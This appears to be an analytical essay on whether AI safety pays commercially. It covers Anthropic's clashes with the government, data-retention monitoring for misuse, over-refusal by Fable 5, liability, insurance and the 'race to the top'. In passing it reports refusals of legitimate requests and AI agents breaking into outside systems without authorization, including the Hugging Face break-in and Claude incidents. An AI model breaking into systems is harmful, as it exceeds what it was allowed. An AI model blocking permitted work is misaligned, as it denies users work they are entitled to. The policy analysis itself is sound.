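Thompson thinks Anthropic is unusual in how it justifies such decisions. He writes, in a passage reproduced in White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, that its safety justifications "work because, to Anthropic, they aren’t justifications". In his view, its staff really believe that they alone take superintelligence seriously enough, so they can support an aggressive commercial decision with a clear conscience. By contrast, he says OpenAI had serious internal conflict in the years after it released ChatGPT, which he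 thinks helps explain how it lost its lead.

Reece (2026) quotes another example from Thompson, about Fable. Thompson saw a "hard-nosed but understandable business decision to cut off would-be competitors", but thought Anthropic's employees would see the same decision as a regrettable step towards keeping AI in responsible hands.

On this account, concern about safety can help a company even if no customer pays for it. Employees who share a mission argue less and stay longer, so the company builds better products. A cautious company could then gain market share because its products are better, and Anthropic's concern about safety would partly explain the quality of its products.

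But the market would then be rewarding belief in the company's mission, and that belief does not always make a company more cautious. Anthropic's belief that it had to stay at the frontier helped it justify weakening its promise to pause. A company could get the unity Thompson describes from a mission that required very little restraint.

The argument is also hard to test, because either commercial motives or conscience could explain almost any decision Anthropic makes. Thompson is essentially comparing two companies that differ in many other ways. Safety researchers recently broke with Anthropic, which suggests that its staff are less united than the argument implies. Customers can also override the company's beliefs. In September, Stratechery attributed Anthropic's retreat from its data-retention rules to its need to make money.

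### The Pentagon designation

Two public clashes with the government offer a rough test of whether caution attracts customers. The first was with the Pentagon, over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million. By May 2026 Anthropic had annualized revenue of $47 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Willison (2026), so the whole contract was worth less than half a percent of a year's revenue at that rate.

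The larger danger was that other companies would drop Claude to protect their own dealings with the Pentagon. That danger was uncertain at first. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted on 2 March that Anthropic had not yet received formal notice, and that its wording might be much narrower than what Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had posted online.

Businesses stayed with Anthropic, which gained 6.3 points in Ramp's data in March, its largest monthly rise. Ramp concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off", which weakened the government's threat. By the time Ramp published the figure, a judge had temporarily blocked the designation, and reports suggested that the Pentagon would let some of its teams keep using Claude. Many companies may have stayed because they did not expect the designation to affect them.

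The legal risk lasted much longer. Anthropic lost before the appeals panel by two votes to one, then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them*, argued that the company had suffered for refusing to seek the president's favor. A month later, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, pointed out that it was still the world's most valuable startup.

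The March figure shows that the designation did not do immediate, widespread damage. It is much weaker evidence that the dispute brought in customers, because Anthropic's growth was already accelerating. The monthly gain was 2.8 points in January and 4.9 in February, most of which came before the order. How much the dispute added depends on what would have happened in March without it:

| Gain expected in March without the dispute | Points the dispute added |
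|---|---|
| 2.8, as in January | 3.5 |
| 4.9, as in February | 1.4 |
| 7.0, if the gain had kept rising by 2.1 points a month | −0.7 |

Under the most generous of these assumptions, the dispute accounts for about a tenth of the 34.4% that Anthropic reached in April. Under the least generous, Anthropic lost customers because of it. None of the assumptions is clearly right.

Other events at about the same time could also explain the new customers. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, so some users may have come to Anthropic mainly to avoid OpenAI. The dispute also kept Anthropic in the news for weeks, which might have attracted buyers who had no opinion about surveillance. And Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, so the timing of the customer gains fits that decision as well as it fits the company's stand against the Pentagon.

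### The June order

In the second clash, customers lost access to two models. On a Friday in June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the only way to comply was to disable both models for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen the technique uncover only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. According to Thompson, the report of the workaround seems to have come from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a major supplier of its computing power.

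Kharazian expected the order to help Anthropic, if it had any effect. He told TechCrunch that the company's best month had been the month the Pentagon designated it a risk, and that being singled out as too dangerous to use creates a huge halo effect. Dong (董) reported the remark in *政府“禁令”反成“背书”？* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The next figures did not support his claim. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) shows that Anthropic gained 1.4 points in June, down from 2.5 in May, while OpenAI was flat in both months. The government's restriction on Fable affected revenue more directly. The Financial Times' *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reported that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the restriction, and then rebounded.

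The June slowdown is not strong evidence against a halo either. Ramp counts a business as an Anthropic customer if it pays for any Anthropic model, so a company that lost Fable but kept paying for Claude Opus, Anthropic's established line of models, still counted. Most of the spending that Ramp could match to a particular Anthropic model went to Opus. By July, Anthropic was also selling to more than three quarters of the Ramp businesses that paid for any AI. That left fewer new customers to win, so growth was likely to slow with or without the order.

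Even a clear jump in June would have been ambiguous, because a model that the government considers too dangerous must be powerful, and a business might want it for that reason without caring how careful its developer is. The halo that Kharazian described would then come from capability, and a reckless developer with an equally strong model could have it too. The Pentagon dispute was closer to a test of caution, since it began when Anthropic refused to do something.

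A third event that summer suggests that safety mattered less to businesses. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and California sued over the attack in November. If many businesses chose their AI supplier for its safety, OpenAI's share of Ramp's businesses should have fallen after the attack, but it rose from 39.7% in July to 40.6% in September. As in March, the timing doesn't prove much, because OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 at a much lower price than Fable's, and Anthropic had security incidents of its own. Still, any loss of customers over the attack was too small to outweigh the appeal of a good, cheap model.

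### How to isolate a safety premium

An experiment could separate safety from the other explanations. Researchers would show purchasing managers pairs of offers that varied at random in price, coding ability, error rate and safety record, and ask which they would buy. If an extra dollar of price lowers the log-odds of choosing an offer by *a*, and a safety feature raises them by *b*, the feature is worth *b*/*a* dollars to the buyer. For example, if *a* were 0.1 per dollar of monthly price per employee and *b* were 0.3 for passing an outside audit, passing would be worth $3 per employee per month, which is a lot for the median firm and almost nothing for the firms that supply most of the revenue.

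The experiment should test each kind of safety separately. One offer might promise fewer leaks of the customer's data, and another might promise stronger safeguards against strangers using the model to make weapons. If buyers would pay more for the first offer, that would support a premium for customer-facing safety, but it would show that they pay for external safety only if they would also pay more for the second.

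People may say they care about safety and then buy the cheaper product, so survey answers would need to be checked against actual purchases. Ramp's economists could use its records to compare groups of customers week by week around the end of February 2026. Suppliers to the Pentagon had a reason to avoid Anthropic after the designation, while most other businesses were exposed only to the publicity. Looking separately at firms that write no software would show whether the dispute attracted anyone besides programmers. A sudden rise in Anthropic's success with first-time buyers in the week of the dispute would be much better evidence that it won customers than strong results for the whole month.

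The effect of the publicity would still be hard to separate from the effect of approval for what Anthropic did. A clearer test would be for an outside auditor to grade all the frontier developers for safety on the same day, when none of them was releasing a model or changing its prices. If developers with unexpectedly good grades then won more new customers than before, and those with unexpectedly bad grades fewer, safety would be the most likely reason. AI developers have not yet agreed to such a test, though car makers have faced them for decades.

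## Safeguards that protect people other than the customer

A buyer may like a developer's reputation for safety but refuse to give anything up to protect strangers. Anthropic tested this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 on the condition that it could keep business customers' conversations for 30 days and search them for signs of misuse. The customers lost some confidentiality, and most of the benefit went to people who might otherwise have been attacked with the model's help.

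### Why Anthropic wanted the data

Many businesses use AI under zero data retention agreements, in which the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic's new rule overrode those agreements for Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. The rule changed nothing for customers without such an agreement.

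Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the rule exists because some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, a user might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. If a filter stops each variation 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a user who tries 300 variations has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A developer that checks each request and then deletes it would never connect the attempts.

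By default, Anthropic employees could not read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open those that automated systems had flagged, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted most conversations after 30 days. But it could keep flagged ones for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

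Attackers do work across sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen passwords and keys between sessions. The case comes from an Anthropic threat report (2026) whose examples involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The retention rule doesn't apply to those models, so the report supports Anthropic's reasoning but doesn't show that the rule would have stopped these attacks.

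The monitoring also benefits customers. A bank would want to know if a thief had stolen its access to Claude and was sending requests that each look ordinary on their own. The safeguard therefore mostly protects people other than the customer, but it also gives the customer some protection.

### What the rule cost Anthropic

The clearest evidence that the rule put buyers off comes from Microsoft. The day after the launch, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention requirements. The government's order did not take the model offline until two days later, on the evening of 12 June, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026), so the order cannot explain Microsoft's decision. Microsoft offered Fable 5 in its Copilot assistant only as a preview that a customer's administrators had to turn on.

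The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions. The DeepLearning.AI article says many businesses also declined to use the model, but gives no number.

In its August risk report, quoted in the same article, Anthropic predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers" used to having nothing stored, and that the company might lose business unless its rivals adopted something similar. A company that wants to be known for making sacrifices has some reason to predict such losses, but Microsoft's reaction supports the prediction.

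Anthropic raised the subject again in its S-1 in October. Mowshowitz links the slow third quarter to retention, customers' dislike of three recent Opus models, the quality of OpenAI's Astra, and a possible seasonal lull, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

The data-retention rule can explain only part of what Ramp called the "mediocre adoption of Fable 5". The model was expensive, it refused some legitimate requests, and the government took it offline three days after its release. The rule was a new problem only for organizations with zero-retention agreements, and they could keep using Opus on their old terms. Anthropic could therefore lose a lot of Fable revenue without losing any customers in Ramp's count. The rule probably cost Anthropic sales to banks, law firms and other businesses with strict duties of confidentiality, but there is no public estimate of how much.

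### The September compromise

In August, OpenAI promised zero data retention to approved business customers using its most capable models. It also previewed a system for detecting misuse across requests without letting its staff read them. The next day, news broke that Anthropic planned to let businesses store the required data in their own cloud accounts. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) traces this news to a Reuters report of 20 August.

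Anthropic announced the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 customers helped design it, so the work had probably begun before OpenAI's offer. Customers store the conversations in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a moving window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons, and send any warnings to the customer's security team.

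The system wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. The public beta followed in late November.

| Terms for customers that want zero retention | Who stores the conversations | Automated checks across sessions | Who reviews the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | Nobody | No | Nobody |
| Fable 5 from June | Anthropic or its cloud partner | Yes | Approved Anthropic staff |
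| Temporary exception from September | Nobody | No | Nobody |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Yes | The customer's staff |

The temporary exception weakened the safeguard. In the announcement that introduced it, Anthropic wrote that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data was "not sufficient". It nevertheless handled eligible customers' interactions this way for at least 12 weeks. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the company also extended the exception to Fable 5.2, a newer model released in November. Some protection remained, because Anthropic still screened each request as it arrived, chose which customers were eligible, and could withdraw the exception if it found misuse.

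The permanent system is harder to judge. It restores the checks across sessions and adds monitoring that zero-retention customers did not have under the terms before June. But Anthropic's reviewers no longer look at the flagged conversations. A bank has a strong reason to act on a warning when a thief has stolen its credentials. It has a weaker reason when its own AI agent has broken into a stranger's system, because its staff would be investigating something for which the bank might be liable.

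Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* argues that customers objected only to who did the reviewing, never to review itself. That fits banks and law firms, whose rules limit who may see certain documents, but some buyers object to a copy existing at all. In a 2025 copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect its zero-retention customers, because it had never had their data.

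Anthropic doesn't charge for the new system, so adopting it mainly takes customers' time, although they also pay their cloud provider for storage. Their adoption is weak evidence of demand for external safety. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that letting Anthropic keep its data costs a law firm 10 in legal work and lost confidentiality, gives it 2 in better security, and prevents 50 of expected harm to strangers. The firm would refuse unless Anthropic cut its price by 8. If the firm can store the data itself at a cost of 1, it ends up 1 better off than with no monitoring, so it accepts, and strangers keep most of their protection. That gain of 1 is enough to explain the firm's choice, so the choice is almost no evidence that the firm values preventing the 50 of harm to strangers.

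In this example of adaptation, commercial pressure first led Anthropic to suspend a safeguard for some customers and then to build a less burdensome version. Customers would have rewarded the company for almost any reduction in their burden, including dropping the monitoring altogether. The monitoring seems to have survived more because Anthropic insisted on it than because customers demanded it.

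### Refusing legitimate requests

Safeguards can also make a model less useful. When Fable 5 received certain questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, it could pass them to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in under 5% of sessions, but the filter can still be a serious problem for a biologist who runs into it every day. The company that spoke on *All-In* about its scientific work expected to change suppliers for that reason.

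Not all restrictions on AI models protect the public. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its approach after a backlash over Fable 5 silently downgrading some requests. The company said it would still downgrade some of them, partly because its terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing AI systems. A customer who resents that rule may not object to safeguards that protect other people.

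Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with fewer interruptions on the same day that it changed its retention terms. It said that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

An 85% drop in interventions could mean that the filter is more accurate or that it is laxer. Suppose that 100 of every million biology questions come from people planning harm. A filter that stops 95 of these and 2% of the rest will intervene about 20,100 times, almost always against legitimate users. A more accurate filter could intervene only about 3,000 times and still stop all 95. But if Anthropic had made the old filter less sensitive to every kind of question, the same reduction could leave it stopping only about 14 of the harmful ones. To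 tell which happened, outsiders would need to know how many harmful questions each version stops, and they can't get that from the number of interventions.

OpenAI, by contrast, said it would limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, and warned that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work. In Ramp's September figures, OpenAI's share of businesses rose by about one point and Anthropic's by 0.2 points. If buyers mainly wanted fewer restrictions, Anthropic should have gained on OpenAI. Buyers may have wanted Astra enough to put up with its safeguards. A single month proves little, but it suggests that a developer with a strong new model can annoy some customers and still gain market share.

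### The move to cheaper models

Ramp's spending data show more clearly what buyers will give up to save money. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by the time of Ramp's update on August. Frontier models such as Opus, Fable and OpenAI's Sol accounted for 45% of tokens, down from a peak of 53% in August but still above their share at the start of July. Some businesses had made cheaper models the default for all their staff.

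Businesses have good reason to monitor their AI spending. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant described a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Ramp called the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding products minimal.

Most of the growth went to standard models such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Terra, which come from the same developers, so the shift does not show that customers are fleeing safeguards. A business that moves from Fable to Sonnet is no longer subject to the retention rule, but it also gives up a model that could do more harm if misused. The move may reduce Anthropic's income without making anyone less safe.

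A switch to open models would matter most for external safety, because businesses can run them on their own machines, where no developer can monitor use or refuse requests. That switch is still small. Of the businesses that paid for AI, 5.8% used platforms that offer open models in June and 6.4% did in August. Ramp found that 96.4% of the June group also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee that month, about 23 times as much as the typical business that paid for AI, so they seem to be adding cheap models for particular tasks.

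Price sensitivity still makes external safety harder to pay for, because a buyer who gives up capability to save money is unlikely to pay much extra to protect strangers. Ramp's records cannot measure this effect, because no developer sells the same model with and without its external safeguards. Anthropic came closest in September, when it relaxed its retention terms while keeping Fable's base price at $10 per million input tokens. But Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company also made a 75% cut to the charge for rereading information the model had already processed, so any rise in demand could have come from the lower charge.

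### Customers after the Hugging Face break-in

Buyers might respond more strongly to an actual attack than to the terms of a safeguard. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was an outsider, and OpenAI's customers were unharmed.

In August, the first full month after the break-in, OpenAI's share of the businesses in Ramp's data rose by 0.09 percentage points to 39.8%, while Anthropic's rose by 0.34 points. OpenAI grew more slowly than business use of AI as a whole. This could mean that the break-in put off a few buyers, or that it put off none and Anthropic had a slightly better month.

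A change of 0.09 points is too small to interpret. Ramp later lowered its August figure for OpenAI by 0.3 points, more than three times the reported gain. Earlier in the year, OpenAI lost about 4% of its business customers each month, or about 1.6% of all the businesses in the data. If the break-in had raised departures by 10%, OpenAI would have lost an extra 0.16 points. That would be a real reaction by customers, but too small to distinguish from the revisions.

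Large companies also take time to change suppliers. A business with a yearly contract might decide in August to leave OpenAI but still be paying it until the spring.

Later figures make a large loss less likely. OpenAI's share reached 40.6% in September and stayed there in October. Total AI spending in the sample rose 1.65% in October to a new peak, according to Kharazian, so businesses weren't abandoning AI in general either. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that OpenAI earned $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter and said more than half of its revenue came from business customers. These figures don't show how OpenAI would have done without the break-in, because its new models were attracting customers at the same time.

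Customers who wanted to leave OpenAI over the attack would also have had trouble finding a supplier with a clean record. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Customers cannot punish one developer by switching to its main competitor when both have had similar failures in the same summer.

### Making developers pay through the courts

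Liability would give a developer a reason to protect strangers even if its customers never asked it to. The Hugging Face break-in is a fairly easy case for a court because the victim is known, OpenAI can afford the damages, and nobody disputes whose agents did it.

Catastrophes are much harder. Let Δp be the amount by which some precaution lowers the yearly probability of a disaster, D the damage, A the most the developer could pay, and q the chance that victims win in court. The precaution is worth Δp·D to society each year. To the developer, it is worth only

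Δp·q·min(D, A)

Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly risk of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point, and the developer could pay at most $1 trillion in damages. The precaution saves society an expected $100 billion a year. It saves the developer an expected $10 billion a year if victims are certain to win in court, but only $2 billion if they have a 20% chance. At 20%, the developer would reject a precaution that cost $5 billion a year, even though the benefit to society is 20 times the cost. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award. A disaster would probably also destroy much of the company's market value, leaving even less for the victims.

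In Tsoy's model, which excludes catastrophic risk, it makes no difference whether the law holds the developer or its business customer liable, because they can adjust the fee between them to account for the liability. This result no longer holds when neither of them could pay the damages.

Proof is a separate obstacle, because when a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, a court has to decide how much the model contributed. In its threat report, Anthropic tries to estimate this "uplift", meaning how much faster, wider or deeper an attack went because of AI, which is difficult even for the company that holds the records. Outsiders have much less information. After Anthropic said that its normal safeguards would have prevented its own three incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, published a letter calling this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate"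 while the company withheld the logs.

Zero retention makes the problem worse because it leaves no record of conversations that might show what a model did. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps those records, but in the customer's account. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said whether someone suing the developer could obtain the customer's logs.

### What compulsory insurance would add

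*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers could correct some of these failures. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has a stake in the answer, although the company did not fund the research.

Insurance can make companies careless because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. But an insurer also has reasons to prevent losses. It can charge riskier clients more, inspect them, set conditions for coverage, refuse to cover them, or make them pay part of each claim. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts prevent more harm than the added carelessness causes.

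Suppose a developer could pay only $20 billion of a $100 billion loss. A precaution that lowers the yearly risk of that loss from 2% to 1% would save the developer an expected $200 million a year in damages. If the precaution costs $600 million a year, the developer won't take it. But if the law requires insurance for the full $100 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the precaution lowers the premium from $2 billion to $1 billion a year. The developer saves $400 million a year after paying for the precaution, while a careless rival pays the higher premium. Market selection would then favour the cautious developer, even if no customer knew or cared about the precaution.

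If the insurer charged both developers the same premium, the cautious one would gain nothing by spending the $600 million. The insurer therefore has to tell them apart, which is difficult when disasters are rare. A developer would have a 99% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe if its yearly risk were 0.1%, and a 60% chance if it were 5%. Yet the fair premium for $100 billion of cover is $100 million at the lower risk and $5 billion at the higher. The insurer would have to rely on inspections and expert judgement, and would face the same weak tests and limited access that hold back outside auditors.

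Competition can corrupt insurers too. Trout cites critics who found insurers underpricing risks to win market share, or encouraging clients to hide information and comply only superficially. Trout's preferred remedy is a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. The requirement would encourage a few large developers to share one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, and so would have a reason to want the other developers inspected. The requirement would forbid developers to insure themselves through wholly owned subsidiaries, since the money would never leave the corporate group.

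Trout expects insurance to add little for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's buyers, because customers already press companies to prevent those. Insurance has the most to add where a catastrophe would hurt people other than the buyers, which is also where buyers seem least willing to pay for safeguards.

However, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe could cost more than the whole insurance industry can pay. A policy with a $100 billion limit would still reward a developer for making a $10 trillion disaster less likely, but only as much as if the disaster cost $100 billion. Governments might pay for the rest, and a developer that expects a bailout has less reason to prevent the loss. Trout thinks such insurance is unlikely to appear without legislation. A developer that bought it voluntarily would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to the victims, and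 its rivals would not have that expense.

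## Whether one cautious developer can raise standards across the industry

One careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the industry can remain dangerous even if a cautious developer prospers. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one cautious developer eliminated its own risk, the total would fall to 7.8%. If its example also led the other four to cut their risk by a quarter, to 1.5% each, the total would fall to 5.9%, so its influence on its rivals would reduce the total risk by about as much as eliminating its own risk did.

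Anthropic's founders justify the company largely by arguing that one successful cautious developer can lead its rivals to adopt better safety practices. They call this a "race to the top".

### The argument for leading by example

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic set out to show that "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". In his second essay on the subject, Amodei describes how this should change other companies. They can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its responsible practices to hire the best people. The public can also oversee the whole industry better when Anthropic publishes detailed risk analyses. He stresses that the plan is not to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

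His main evidence comes from recruiting. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Customers seem unwilling to pay much to protect strangers, but hiring could still push developers to be more cautious, because a researcher may prefer an employer that protects strangers and frontier developers compete hard for good researchers. However, Amodei is describing his own company's influence from memory, and he gives no example of a practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what researchers want.

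Amodei also admits that although the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Who followed Anthropic, and when

Safety policies offer a better test than recruiting stories because their publication dates are known. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The idea came partly from outside the industry. The nonprofit now called METR had designed the general framework, and Anthropic credited it.

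| Date | What developers published | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Britain was preparing the first AI safety summit for November |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in a trial version | The summit had ended about six weeks earlier |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A second summit opened in Seoul four days later |
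| February 2025 | Frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and a draft from xAI | A deadline agreed at Seoul fell that month |

The two earliest followers provide the best evidence of copying. OpenAI's framework was structured much like Anthropic's, with levels of danger, tests to determine which level a model had reached, and safeguards for each. OpenAI said it would not release a model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards, or continue developing one whose risk stayed above "high". Google DeepMind also tied its safeguards to capability thresholds.

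But Anthropic and OpenAI were also responding to governments. In July 2023, before Anthropic's policy existed, seven developers had promised the White House that they would test their models for biological and cybersecurity dangers. Britain then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit, and the topics it listed included rules for scaling up capabilities. The timing therefore doesn't show how much of the influence on OpenAI came from Anthropic and how much came from Britain.

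The cluster in February 2025 is easier to explain, because the companies were meeting a government deadline. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies had promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they had set. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI and Amazon published theirs as it opened.

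Still, the promises at Seoul closely resembled the design that METR and Anthropic had introduced, so a company that met the deadline was indirectly copying Anthropic, whether or not it cared about losing recruits or customers to it. This supports the claim that a cautious developer gives governments a model to work from, but offers much less support for the claim that market forces spread the model.

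The dates also raise doubts about how much commercial success the strategy needs. Anthropic was worth a tiny fraction of its later value when it wrote the policy that others imitated. It probably had to be a serious developer for others to take its policy seriously, but it didn't have to be the leader.

Evidence about conduct is scarcer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, but it had already warned that its coming models would pose greater biological risks, so both companies may have reached the same problem at about the same time.

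### What became law, and what the companies weakened

California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, took effect in January 2026, more than two years after Anthropic's first policy. The law requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law. Under the EU's code of practice for complying with its AI Act, developers are also expected to have such a framework.

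California's legislators turned the voluntary practice of publishing a policy into a legal duty, but they did not require developers to promise to pause. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the revised policy and a justification within 30 days. The law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its own promise to pause in February 2026.

California had considered a stronger rule in 2024. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Anthropic gave it only lukewarm support after asking for amendments, and the governor vetoed it. Two of the opponents had already published safety frameworks, so a company can apparently copy a cautious rival's policy and still resist a law that would make a similar policy enforceable.

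Companies can copy loopholes too. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note to its policy saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 revision that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar protections. OpenAI's provision about careless rivals followed in April. Each company could have thought of this independently, since the argument about marginal risk is fairly obvious. But the order of these changes fits a race to weaker promises at least as well as the earlier dates fit a race to stronger ones.

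### What another competitor adds

The case against founding a cautious developer is that the industry's total risk should be compared with what it would be if that company didn't exist. In the five-developer example, the other four developers, with a 2% risk each, produce a total risk of 7.8%. If a fifth joins with a risk of 0.5%, it has to reduce each rival's risk by about 6% to bring the total back to 7.8%. If its arrival instead makes the others hurry, raising each one's risk to 2.5%, the total rises to about 10%.

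Most economic models of AI races support this worry, but they leave out the main benefit Amodei claims, which is that an entrant can improve its rivals' safety methods.

There is some direct evidence that Anthropic sped up a rival even while holding back its own product. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's executives hurried to launch ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and publicly available chatbots.

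Without Anthropic, OpenAI might still have released ChatGPT a few months later, and Google, Meta and Chinese companies would still have joined the race. The episode shows that a cautious entrant can speed up its rivals, but it doesn't show by how much over several years.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic causes others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward "the top", and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, when the developer promoting it isn't in the lead, so Mowshowitz sees little reason to accept the extra acceleration that comes from leading.

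A cautious developer may also make the race respectable, since some people who fear AI may help a company that shares their fears build systems they would otherwise have refused to work on. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts that researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed with Coxon and estimated the chance at above 10% within ten years.

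When critics talk about respectability, they mean that someone with Hubinger's estimate works at a frontier developer. Whether this increases the danger depends on what such people would otherwise do. Anthropic is an improvement if they would otherwise work for a less careful developer, but it adds their talent to the race if they would otherwise campaign against the technology or do something unrelated. Nobody seems to have measured which is more common.

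### Removing the penalty for caution

A minimum standard that applies to every developer makes the least careful ones take more precautions, whether or not they admire their cautious rivals. This reduces the disadvantage cautious developers face.

In the earlier example of market shares, the cautious developer's revenue doubled every year while its rival's grew by a factor of 2.2. If a law made the rival use 15% of its computing power for safety instead of 10%, and this slowed its growth to a factor of 2.1, the cautious developer would hold 38% of the market after ten years instead of 28%. It would still be losing market share, but the law would have cut its growth disadvantage by about half without requiring anything new from it.

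In Gan's model, a common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, but only because it binds every developer in the race. The benefit disappears if serious competitors are outside the rule, and the proposals of late 2026 fall well short of covering every developer.

### Amodei's two essays on pacing

In his first essay, in September, Amodei proposed slowing AI models' improvement without stopping their training. He said he was convinced by AI's growing role in building its own successors and by OpenAI's agents having broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

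Amodei's plan begins with evaluators who work inside each company and have the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and would examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. The third is to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, if anyone can verify that they comply.

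The second essay, in November, turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing frontier AI development more generally. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says he wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

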